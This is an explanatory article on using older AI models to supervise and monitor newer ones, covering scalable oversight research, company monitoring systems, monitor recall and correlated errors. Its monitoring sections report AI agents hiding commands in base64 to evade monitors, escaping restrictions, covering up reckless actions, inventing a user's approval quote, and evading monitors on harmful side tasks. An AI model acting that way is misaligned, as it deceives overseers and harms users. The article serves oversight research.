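# Supervising newer AI models with older ones: how it is done, how the gap is measured, and where it fails

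## What an older model is asked to do when it supervises a newer one

Companies that build AI models use other AI models to check them. The supervisor is the model or person that judges the work of another model, called the supervised model. The supervisor is often an older and less capable model than the one it supervises. Developers do this because their newest models produce more work than people can read, some of it better than human reviewers could do themselves, and because a new model hasn't been in use long enough for anyone to trust its work without checking. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to help a supervisor judge work that it could not reliably judge unaided.

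In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to supervise a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff had begun to use Mythos Preview as a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself until it considers the task finished. A request to rewrite one part of a large program can produce changes to dozens of files within minutes. The agent also leaves a record of its commands, their results and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before and while it acts. People at the company read very few of these records. Opus 4.6 reads them first, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview.

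Opus 4.6 checked the agents for misbehaviour in two passes. In the first, it read what the agents wrote, including their reasoning, and in the most common set-ups it read all of it. In the second, it also saw the material the agent was responding to. This pass covered a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent in those set-ups took an action, plus everything flagged in the first pass. Software then filtered out the usual false alarms and summarised the rest, and researchers read the most worrying cases, about fifty a week. These checks took place after the agents had acted, so the engineer's change might already have been in use when a person first looked at it. Anthropic accepted the delay partly because its staff could reverse many of the actions that worried it.

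The monitor's task is mostly reading and grading. In Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* (2026), sixteen language models read coding agents' records and scored each for severity from 1 to 10. The models checked for exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad class of other safety and security problems. The researchers had planted these failures, so they knew which records were bad, but a company that monitors its own agents usually doesn't.

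### Grading for training, and checking in use

The older model in this case was checking the work of a newer model already in use. Supervisors also supply the judgements a model learns from, and the two jobs go wrong in different ways.

To train a model, a developer needs some signal of how well each attempt went. Sometimes the signal is automatic, as in Go, where the rules determine who won. A result like this, which is known independently of the supervisor, is called ground truth. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) pointed out that most useful tasks have no automatic signal, so somebody has to demonstrate the task or judge the result. People cannot judge every attempt, because a model in training makes far too many. The usual remedy is a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's feedback on a sample of attempts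 to predict the feedback they would give. The developer then uses those predictions as the score that training is meant to raise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) put this method at the centre of its research plan.

A model trained to raise a score will find the places where the score is wrong. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. A consistent error in a grader therefore does more damage than an occasional wrong mark, because training steers the model towards whatever the grader overvalues.

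A monitor's verdict determines whether a person reviews a case or whether an action goes ahead. Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs: its recall, the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of good cases it wrongly flags. If the monitor misses a bad case, it fails to prevent any harm that follows. The supervised model doesn't learn from the monitor's verdicts unless somebody uses them to train it.

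Developers now also use monitors during training, where the model could learn to evade them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026 and added a classifier to watch them. Anthropic modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Over the same period, the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other work its agents do internally.

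### Why anyone would choose the weaker checker

A second copy of a new model is the most able checker available, but it has the same gaps as the first. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) went through the logs of his own projects and found 51 cases where a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already approved. The other model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's logs, and he did not compare this with a second review by Claude, which might have caught some of the same bugs. The result is also better evidence for using a different model than for using an older one. Still, Claude's approval was weak evidence that these changes were sound.

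The other worry is that a new model might have goals it was concealing from its developer, and that a copy of it used as a monitor might share those goals and deliberately overlook what it saw. Anthropic considered this possibility because it had used Claude models extensively as graders and monitors in building and testing Mythos Preview. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand, choosing a substantial share of them by methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and saw no sign of deliberate tampering. They also set up scenarios that might tempt a model to cover for another instance of itself. They saw nothing alarming, though Anthropic conceded that the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Opus 4.6, the older model, did most of the grading in that test.

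An older model's main advantage as a supervisor is its track record. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and concluded that it had no coherent dangerous goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for that conclusion. The finding about deception matters because good behaviour in tests reassures a developer only if the model could not have faked it, and a weaker model is less able to do so. A trusted model is one that its developer has reason to believe will not deliberately mislead, usually because it is less capable or has a longer record of use. The vetting delay is the time between a model's first use and the point at which its developer trusts it to supervise others. This delay can be short, as Opus 4.6 was reading its successor's records two months after the assessment.

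A developer might want this kind of supervision even for a model it thinks well of. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said in the same passage that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up on more dangerous climbs. Early versions had sometimes taken reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and in rare cases appeared to cover them up.

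An older model may still be a poor supervisor. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a model with imperfect alignment may judge badly because of its own hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it. Even a harmless model can be fooled. Anthropic's argument for letting one agent supervise another, when each misbehaves only rarely, also assumes that the two will not fail on the same occasions, but successive models from one company may well share some failings.

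The capability gap is the difference in ability between the supervised model and its supervisor on the work being judged. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report that the company published in August 2026, quotes a passage that describes a still stronger internal model as an improvement on its predecessor, but not as large a jump as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The gap in the opening example was large because the monitor was a model from before that jump and the agent was one from after it.

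### How a supervisor falls behind

A supervisor may understand less than the model it supervises. Leike and colleagues write that an outcome can be hard to judge because it is very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's whole network, or because its effects arrive late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. More time does not necessarily help, since a reader who cannot follow a proof may still be unable to follow it days later.

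Human supervision may also be too slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that an agent might take too many actions for people to check, or take them too fast. Programmers already face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's customers said that many changes were skimmed when they needed a proper reading. An AI supervisor reads much faster than a person, but the reading can still be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).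 METR's small team gave much of the reading to AI, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the end, the investigators still had doubts about whether the AI readers' reports were truthful.

The older model may also see only part of what happened. A monitor that reads an agent's output without the prompt can miss a reckless action that would be harmless in another context. Sampling leaves further gaps. Outside the most common set-ups, Anthropic's first monitor read 5 per cent of the reasoning that came with signs of tool use. The company acknowledged that a model aware enough of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, though it thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them. Monitorability is how well a supervisor can detect a model's undesired behaviour from its actions, outputs and reasoning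 text. It depends heavily on the chain of thought. If that text reflects what drives the model's actions, even a fairly weak supervisor can spot a bad plan that the model has spelled out. Otherwise, the supervisor has to work backwards from the actions, which is much harder.

These problems need to be distinguished because their remedies differ. Extra copies of a supervisor will clear a backlog, and fuller records will supply the information it lacked. Neither helps much when a supervisor has the whole record and plenty of time but cannot detect the error in the code.

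### Where the idea came from

In the early literature, the supervisors were people, and they lacked time. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on each training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones and letting the robot learn when the quick ones could be relied on.

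In 2018 two groups worked on tasks that a person could not judge even with hours to spare. Christiano and colleagues proposed building up the training signal in steps. A person faced with a hard question breaks it into smaller ones, passes those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a somewhat better assistant, so the person and the copies can handle somewhat harder questions in the next round. They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The experiment could not show whether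 people can split up real tasks in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

Leike and colleagues proposed training a chain of AI agents. People train the first agent with their own feedback, then use it to help them evaluate a second, more capable agent, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a person would rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar, since reading every draft would take far too long. The scheme depends on judging a result being easier than producing it for many tasks, an assumption that nearly all work in this field needs in some form. This is clearly true of some mathematical problems, such as finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, which can be very hard even though checking a proposed route takes moments. A bare yes-or-no answer is an exception because judging it is as hard as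 working it out, but Leike and colleagues thought that asking for an explanation would usually make judging easier again. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent would grow into larger ones in the next.

These proposals were hard to test, because a proper test seemed to require a model better than any human judge, which would leave no one able to grade the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopted a workaround called sandwiching, which Cotra had suggested the year before. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

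Their own experiment was a simplified version that used known correct answers in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. For QuALITY, they had five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words, which was not enough time to read it all. They could chat as much as they liked with a language model that was often wrong.

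| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, untimed for QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. They managed this partly by cross-examining the model, asking for supporting quotations, posing the question again in a new conversation, and trusting its facts but not its arithmetic. But the study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants counted on each task, after the researchers had excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor does not.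 When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, the answer was right 81 per cent of the time, and participants accepted some plausible false claims even when they felt sure.

Bowman and colleagues also changed what "scalable oversight" meant. In 2016 it meant making good use of limited human attention, and by 2022 it meant supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Under the later definition, the weak supervisor no longer had to be a person. Researchers could replace the non-expert with a weaker model and train a stronger one on its labels, or have it judge other models' arguments and criticisms. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines the field as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and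 studies nested oversight, in which each supervised model becomes the next supervisor.

*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies instead supervise their agents with methods from AI control, a related line of research. These methods are meant to work even if the supervised model is trying to defeat them. Having an older model read a newer one's records and pass the worst to a person is an AI control method.

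## Choosing the supervisor: trust against ability

When a company uses one AI model to monitor others, an older monitor may be too weak to notice a problem, but one as new as the model it monitors may notice the problem and withhold it. Anthropic has used older models as monitors. In the system OpenAI described in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time.

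A company can also pick a small, cheap model, a model from another developer, or several models together. Besides trust, ability and cost, the choice depends on independence, meaning how much a supervisor's mistakes differ from those of the supervised model and any other supervisor.

| Supervisor | Trust | Ability | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same company | Longer record of use, less able to deceive | Falls behind with each new release | Not always lower than a newer model's | Limited, because its training was similar |
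| Newest model | Short record, may share the supervised model's goals | Highest | Usually high | Lowest, since it is often a copy of the supervised model |
| Small model | Less able to scheme, but may inherit faults from a larger one | Uneven | Lowest | Low within a family |
| Another company's model | Less likely to share hidden goals, but harder to inspect | Can match the newest model | Its price, plus the risk of sharing confidential records | Usually highest |
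| Several models | One model cannot easily hide a case from the rest | Best in tests, by a small margin | The sum of its members | Good if the members come from different families |

### The newest model as monitor

GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored 99.9 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents. For each conversation, it received everything the agent had seen and done, including its commands and chain of thought. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

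Over five months, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Some agents wrote commands in base64, an encoding that hides text from simple filters, to get around monitors. Others called different versions of themselves to escape restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. A few tried to slip instructions to their users. In one such case, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

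In a public exchange with Marcus Williams, who worked on the system, a critic objected that OpenAI was using its latest AI to monitor itself, and that a scheming model could decide not to report what it saw. Williams agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. He still thought the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now, partly because the main misalignment OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task or appearing to. He added that OpenAI checks every record several times with different monitors, including older models. The two companies' practices therefore differ less than their choice of main monitor suggests.

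His argument is good if over-eagerness is the only fault. An agent that disables a safety check to finish its own job has no stake in another agent's job, and a copy of it working as a monitor completes its task by reporting what it finds. But a model too eager to appear finished might also give a confident verdict on a long record it had only partly read. The argument is also somewhat circular, because much of the evidence that these models are over-eager and not disloyal comes from the monitors, so it can't settle whether the monitors are loyal.

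Using an older model doesn't necessarily save money either. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that GPT-5 and its successors are among OpenAI's cheapest models per token, and that GPT-4 costs more. The "mini" models would be cheaper, but the same person warned that OpenAI trains them to imitate the large models, which might pass on the large models' misalignment.

OpenAI has published little evidence of how much its monitor misses. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other cases, but employees may notice only the obvious ones. When someone asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, Williams replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack. He expected the monitor to detect this because OpenAI's models reason in readable text and seem unable to control what that text contains. He also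 said it was a high priority to test the monitor by attacking it deliberately and by training models to disguise their reasoning. But readable reasoning helps an older monitor just as much, so it is a weak argument for choosing the newest one.

### Older models as monitors

As Anthropic has developed newer agents, it has also adopted newer monitors. In February 2026, Opus 4.5 monitored Opus 4.6, then the newest model. By April, Opus 4.6 was monitoring Mythos Preview. By August, when Anthropic published a risk report covering Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model known as Model 2, Opus 4.8 had joined Opus 4.6 as a monitor. The company does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low",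 citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, lists how much of the internal traffic each monitor read. In the table, a completion is what a model writes in one turn, and a tool call is an instruction to a program, such as to delete a file.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What it sees | Share it reads |
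|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent set-ups | Opus 4.6 | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Completion only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent set-ups | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
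| All other traffic | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text from agent set-ups reached Opus 4.8 at some point. These figures describe the system in mid-July, before Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

The choice of monitor does not matter if no monitor reads the record. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. According to the same commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher risk rating occurred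 in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

### Grounds for trusting a monitor

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February, explains why the company trusted Opus 4.5 and earlier models, which had run or scored many of the tests. The main reason was that people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. Anthropic also drew some assurance from Opus 4.5's record, since a model that had consistently behaved as expected in real use was unlikely to have subtly sabotaged the tests. These grounds apply to Opus 4.5 as an evaluator, so Opus 4.8 would need its own review and record to be trusted as a monitor on the same basis.

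Both grounds for trust are weakest when the supervisor is careful. Human reviewers can catch a model that misjudges work they understand, but they may miss the same subtle fault it missed. A clean record is not conclusive either, since Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could in principle avoid every risk of exposure for many months after its release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for current models because it would expect to see less successful attempts first.

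In a pilot test, the company also measured how many attacks the monitor caught. Opus 4.5 flagged 91 per cent of 187 synthetic records with subtle attacks, 98 per cent of 46 attack records from outside researchers, all 37 records generated by the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all five real records that people had edited by hand to contain an attack. But the attacks were not a very demanding test. Anthropic describes the Claude 3.7 Sonnet records as simple, and the people who edited the real ones did not revise them to get past a monitor.

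Catching an attack also depends on more than recall at this stage. The monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, Sonnet 4.5 threw out the common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest along with about 20 full records. The pilot did not measure how many genuine attacks Sonnet 4.5 would have thrown out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a harder test. It used SHADE-Arena, a collection of long tasks, each paired with a harmful side task. Researchers told the new model to complete both without arousing suspicion, while Opus 4.8 monitored it with the prompt that Anthropic uses on its internal agents. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 16 to 17 per cent of attempts when Opus 4.8 could read its reasoning, and in about 25 per cent when the reasoning was hidden.

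In LinuxArena, where the agent operates a real Linux machine, Mythos 5.1 completed a harmful side task undetected by Opus 4.8 in about 13 per cent of attempts with extended thinking and 22 per cent without it, the highest rates of any model Anthropic has released. These percentages count every attempt, including those in which the agent failed to do the harm. Without extended thinking, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task about half the time, so Opus 4.8 missed more than two in five of the completed attacks.

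The researchers searched for the prompts that made each model stealthiest, so the results measure what Mythos 5.1 can do when instructed, not how often it would try on its own. They also did not repeat the test with a newer model as the monitor, so the results don't show whether replacing the older supervisor would help. A stronger monitor might have caught most of these attacks, or the attacks might have left too little in the record for any monitor to find.

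In ordinary use, monitors have caught misconduct by newer models, at least when it was visible in the text. In one case, a check required Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, to get the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model invented a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic found this sort of behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A monitor doesn't need great ability to spot an invented quotation, as long as it can see what the user actually wrote.

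Anthropic's argument for its safeguards doesn't require the monitors to catch every attempt. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that a model bent on serious harm would probably make several attempts, some of them in monitored traffic, and that the monitors would detect at least one, after which staff would intervene. How convincing this is depends on how much of the traffic the monitors read and whether they recognise an attempt when they read one. A monitor that reads a random quarter of actions has a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one of ten attempts. One that reads 0.2 per cent has only an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one of a hundred, and the model would have to make about 350 attempts for that chance to reach 50 per cent.

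The argument also assumes, like the February assessment of Opus 4.6, that current models are poor at acting covertly. *Anthropic Risk Report* warns that a dangerous attempt might look much like the misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate. The commentary also cites tests in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites on three occasions. The company discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

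### What an older or cheaper monitor gives up

Older models can be worse monitors even of work that nobody is trying to hide. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared sixteen models and found that Opus 4.8 was the best single judge of how serious a failure was, at 42 cents a record. Sonnet 5 came close at 19 cents. Apollo recommended against using Opus 4.6 alone, because other models did better or cost less. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to read the largest share of its agents' output, so it accepted somewhat weaker monitoring in exchange for a longer track record.

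Small models varied widely as judges. Gemini 3 Flash was the best low-budget one, at four cents a record, but Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to grade how well the agent had done its job instead of what it had done wrong. Letting models reason before they answered improved the small ones considerably but made almost no difference to the strongest. Checking a million records would cost a company $40,000 at four cents each and $420,000 at 42 cents, so using a decent small model may be the only way to check them all.

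The comparison's central weakness is that it rewarded judges for agreeing with other AI models. Apollo's reference scores came from a more elaborate pipeline of models, which were told what failure the researchers had planted. The researchers had adjusted the pipeline until its scores matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases that they reviewed by hand. This makes the reference credible for ordinary failures, but less credible for failures that people and AI models both tend to misjudge.

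### When a second check adds little

OpenAI runs several monitors over each record, and Anthropic runs two over part of its traffic. Extra monitors help less if they make the same mistakes as the others.

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the pair still misses 10 per cent and the second monitor adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 per cent. Each monitor looks equally good on its own in all three cases.

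Apollo Research measured how far each judge's score differed from the reference score on each record, then checked whether pairs of judges erred in the same direction. Errors were strongly correlated within some model families. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. These are correlations between errors in severity scores, not between missed faults. If misses were equally correlated, about 8 per cent of faults would get past both monitors in the example, so adding the second would hardly be worthwhile.

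One of Apollo's cases shows such a shared error. An agent whose only task was to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8 out of 10. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but gave it a 2, on the grounds that the fix was correct and the system was internal. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. A company that sent only cases scored above 6 to a person would have missed this one, however many of the three Claude models it used as judges.

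The GPT models have a bias of their own. When an agent saved a website token that was public by design, GPT-5.5 scored the act 7 and the small GPT-5.4 Nano scored it 8, although it was harmless and had a reference score of 2. Using judges from different companies helped because some of their biases were in opposite directions. Running the same judge repeatedly helped much less because it averages out the judge's random variation but not its bias.

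In Apollo's test, every winning combination of two or three judges used models from more than one company, but the gains were modest. The correlation between the judges' ranking and the reference ranking rose from 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone to 0.92 for a trio of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost 89 cents a record. Apollo also picked the best combinations using the same data it scored them on, which inflates the result. Cheap models were better value. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano together cost 4.4 cents a record, and pairs of cheap models often beat a single expensive one.

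Mixing models from different companies may help less as models improve. Apollo found that stronger models agreed more, even across families. Goel and colleagues had reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Counting how often two models agree would not have shown this, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance, then divided the remainder by its maximum possible value. Their measure, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, uses the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer, not just the answer it picks.

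For example, two models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence, would agree on about 81.3 per cent of the questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their agreement is 8.7 percentage points above that chance level, out of a possible 18.7, so their similarity is 8.7/18.7, or about 0.46. Models with independent errors would score 0, and identical models would score 1.

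The same problem arises between a supervisor and the model it supervises. Even an honest monitor will approve faulty code if it shares the agent's misconception about how a library works. This complicates Anthropic's reliance on older Claude models. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe in part because its training and abilities resembled those of Opus 4.5, which had a good record. But the more similar two models are, the more likely they are to share blind spots.

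### Bias towards a model's own family

A supervisor may also judge work more leniently if it believes a related model produced it. Anthropic tests for this by giving a Claude model records of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions, and telling it either that Claude produced the record or that another company's model did. The record is the same in both cases, so any difference in the score comes from the label. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards records labelled as Claude's, by 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

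A tenth of a point would change the outcome only for cases already close to the alert threshold, and a company can remove the label. The test would not detect a model that recognised Claude's style without being told, because it would do so in both conditions and the effect would cancel out. Goel and colleagues found that, even without labels, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for differences in accuracy. Using a judge from a different model family might reduce this favouritism, but hiding the author's name would not.

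This kind of leniency is also different from deliberate collusion. A model with a small average bias might never collude, or it might collude only when the stakes are high.

### A rule for choosing

A company can sensibly start with the trusted model, provided it tests that model on failures as subtle as the supervised model could produce. To do this, the company plants failures in real records, has a model as strong as the supervised one devise the harder ones, and checks whether each failure reaches the person who is supposed to see it. If the trusted model catches enough of them, given the harm that missed failures could cause, it should be the main monitor. A small model can read what the trusted model is too expensive to cover, as long as the company tests it in the same way.

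If the trusted model misses too many failures, the newest model should also read the same records. People don't need to trust the newest model to follow up its alarms, because they can check each one against the record. They should give little weight to a lack of alarms, because they can't tell whether the model found nothing or is hiding something. A model from another company is worth adding when tests show that the first two miss the same failures. Combinations of monitors should be compared by the share of failures that every monitor misses, which can't be calculated from their separate scores. A model that supplies training labels needs further tests for consistent errors.

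The case for leading with the newest model would be stronger if such models reliably reported copies of themselves in scenarios they could not distinguish from real work, or if a new monitor caught most of the LinuxArena attacks that Opus 4.8 missed. A confirmed case of a monitor concealing what it had seen would greatly weaken the case, and would also cast doubt on older models that the same company had trained by similar methods. If models from different companies keep becoming more alike in their mistakes, adding a third AI reader will help less and less, and the money will be better spent paying people to read a random sample of the records that every monitor has passed.

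## Measuring the gap before relying on the supervisor

A developer can measure how far a supervisor has fallen behind by having it judge work that the developer can already mark. The new model attempts tasks such as maths problems with published answers or programming tasks with tests, and the developer marks each attempt right or wrong. The supervisor then judges the same attempts without seeing the marks, and the developer compares its verdicts with the marks.

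The comparison should produce both recall and a false-positive rate, because overall agreement can look good even when the supervisor is useless. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. A rater who accepts every answer without reading it is right 90 per cent of the time and catches no mistakes. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of good work that the supervisor approves, gives this rater 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

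The test also needs roughly 140 bad cases to measure a recall of about 90 per cent to within five points either way. If the new model fails on 2 per cent of its tasks, a developer would have to mark about 7,000 attempts to find that many. Testers therefore choose harder tasks or plant failures, as Apollo Research did.

Checking only the supervisor's alerts doesn't measure recall, though it takes less work. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had a small model warn an AI car buyer whenever an AI seller concealed a fault. They validated this monitor by reading 60 of its alerts, which, as they acknowledge, could show how many alerts were genuine but not how many deceptions the monitor missed.

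A developer also can't rely on the supervisor's confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks. They caught defects much more often on some tasks than on others, but were about equally confident on all of them. When they missed a defect, they had run tests and inspected outputs but had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it.

### Stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot

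The bad cases in the test should come from the new model. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) advises against testing a checker on synthetic errors or another model's, because a checker can be excellent at spotting random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. Fifteen language models, from very small ones up to GPT-4o, each attempted 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Every model then judged solutions from all fifteen without seeing the correct answers. To compare recall fairly, the study used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

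Judges rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the models being judged were stronger. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same company made both Qwen models, so shared blind spots may have widened this gap. But the pattern held for nearly every judge in all three subjects, and also for two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

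Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or never reach an answer, and a judge can notice these errors without understanding the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is still consistent. When another AI model sorted almost 99,000 wrong solutions, it found fewer superficial errors in those from stronger models. Judges also approved slightly more of the strong models' correct solutions, so they may just be more willing to accept work that reads well.

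Coding agents show a similar effect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three AI judges assessed failed attempts to fix software bugs. All three were more likely to approve a failure when it came from a stronger agent, even on the same task. Smaller comparisons on two other sets of agents showed the same trend for most judges, but those sets contained only four and two agents, too few to establish a general rule. A judge's error rate on an older agent is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on a newer one.

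An explanation can make the answer it comes with harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues had three small AI models rate answers from seven others, and found that the most accurate models' explanations were often among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference lay mainly in the wrong answers. They also tested one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, at different stages of its training, using wrong answers to school maths problems that the raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. The model's explanations led the raters to reject 72 per cent of these answers before it was trained on preferences between pairs of responses, and 60 per cent afterwards. The training had probably made the explanations more fluent without making them more informative. In a small study, 19 students judged 84 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation and 81 per cent with one.

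Some of the loss comes from the supervisor's unfamiliarity with the newer model's work, which a developer can fix. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. If a supervisor fails a test on a new model's work, it may therefore be worth retraining it on recent examples before replacing it.

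Replacing the supervisor with the newest model also has a drawback. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the same set of wrong answers from all six without knowing which model wrote each one. Every model's odds of accepting a mistake were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the mistake was its own, after allowing for lenient judges and for mistakes that fooled everyone. A judge that accepted half of other models' mistakes would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of comparable mistakes of its own. If a company switches to a copy of the supervised model, this effect will probably offset some of the benefit of a more capable supervisor.

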